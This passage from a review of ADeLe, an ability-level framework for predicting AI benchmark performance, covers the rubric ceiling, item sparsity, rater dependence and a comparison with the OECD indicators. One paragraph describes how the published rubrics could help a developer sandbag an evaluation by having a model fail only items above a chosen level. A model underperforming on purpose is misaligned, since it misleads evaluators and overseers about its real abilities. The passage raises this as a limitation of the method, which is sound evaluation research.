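Zhou and colleagues apply the same argument to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reported that models' performance collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as the number of pieces grew. They attribute the collapse mainly to volume, because a larger puzzle needs many more moves but not much harder reasoning. That is a reasonable description of the puzzle, but the failure still matters to someone who needs a long task done without errors.

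### The limits of the first version

ADeLe's scales have no upper limit in principle, but its rubrics stop at 5+. The top level for knowledge therefore covers both a graduate exam question and a research calculation like those in *TheoPhysEval*. OpenAI's o1 had already solved 84% of the battery. A model such as GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of the *TheoPhysEval* calculations, would probably solve more than half of the level 5 tasks on most scales. Its ability estimates would then depend heavily on the assumption that it fails at level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide today's top level into levels 5 to 10+ and leave the lower levels unchanged.

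The top level also has very few items on some scales. After filtering, 1,390 level-5 items measure applied-science knowledge, but only 13 measure the modelling of other minds and one measures verbal expression. This follows from the choice of benchmarks. The researchers excluded tasks with long or varied answers, which would naturally test expression, because they are hard to grade automatically.

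Most correlations between scales are low or moderate, but two exceed 0.8, and both involve abstraction and learning. If items that demand a lot of abstraction nearly always demand a lot of logic as well, the results can't show which of the two a system lacks. New items could separate the two demands, for example long but routine deductions that require no new concepts.

GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models, and it was the most predictable of them. It was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, which suggests that GPT-4o hadn't just been rating how hard it found the questions itself. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, the average AUROC on familiar tasks fell only from 0.839 to 0.835, but with a small Llama model it fell to 0.803. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular rater, as long as the rater is capable.

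Unlike factor analysis or item response theory, ADeLe estimates a system's abilities without using other systems' results, so releasing a new model doesn't move the scale. Changing the rater could move it, because if a newer rater gave many items a different level, every older system's profile would have to be recalculated. The mix of items also matters, since the filter works less well when most items make several demands at once.

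Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their published rubrics could also help a developer deceive evaluators. A developer that wanted its model to look weak could have it fail only on items above a chosen level, which would produce a believable profile.

The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since the first version, and has asked other researchers to help build new versions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already uses the rubrics to study propensities, which are a system's tendencies rather than its abilities. Agents will be harder to cover, because a rater can see all of a written question, but the first screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't show what later levels require. A rater would need the game's rules or a record of someone playing it, and the demands would also depend on whether the harness stores earlier moves for the agent.

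### When experts assign the levels: the OECD indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Like ADeLe, they describe AI by levels of ability, but they use a different list of abilities. According to the ADeLe Team, the main difference is that experts decide which level a system has reached on the OECD's indicators, whereas ADeLe calculates the level from the system's answers.

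Experts can assess an ability for which no good test items exist, and they can discount a high score that they suspect is due to contamination. A minister who wants to know roughly what AI can do may also find their conclusion easier to use than ADeLe's 18 curves. But another group of experts might choose a different level, and the level alone doesn't give a probability that the system will solve a particular problem. Researchers can measure how accurate ADeLe's predictions are by comparing them with the system's results.

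The ADeLe Team considers its approach more robust than the OECD's but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and can complement it, especially for policymakers. It also says that the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then build predictive models from them. A comparison in the *Nature* paper gives some reason to doubt this. When GPT-4o rated the same items by Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals, the AUROC on familiar tasks was only 0.659. Bloom's taxonomy is much coarser than either ADeLe's list or the OECD's, so this doesn't show that the OECD's abilities would predict badly. Researchers could test them by turning the OECD's levels into rubrics, rating the same 16,108 items and comparing the predictions.
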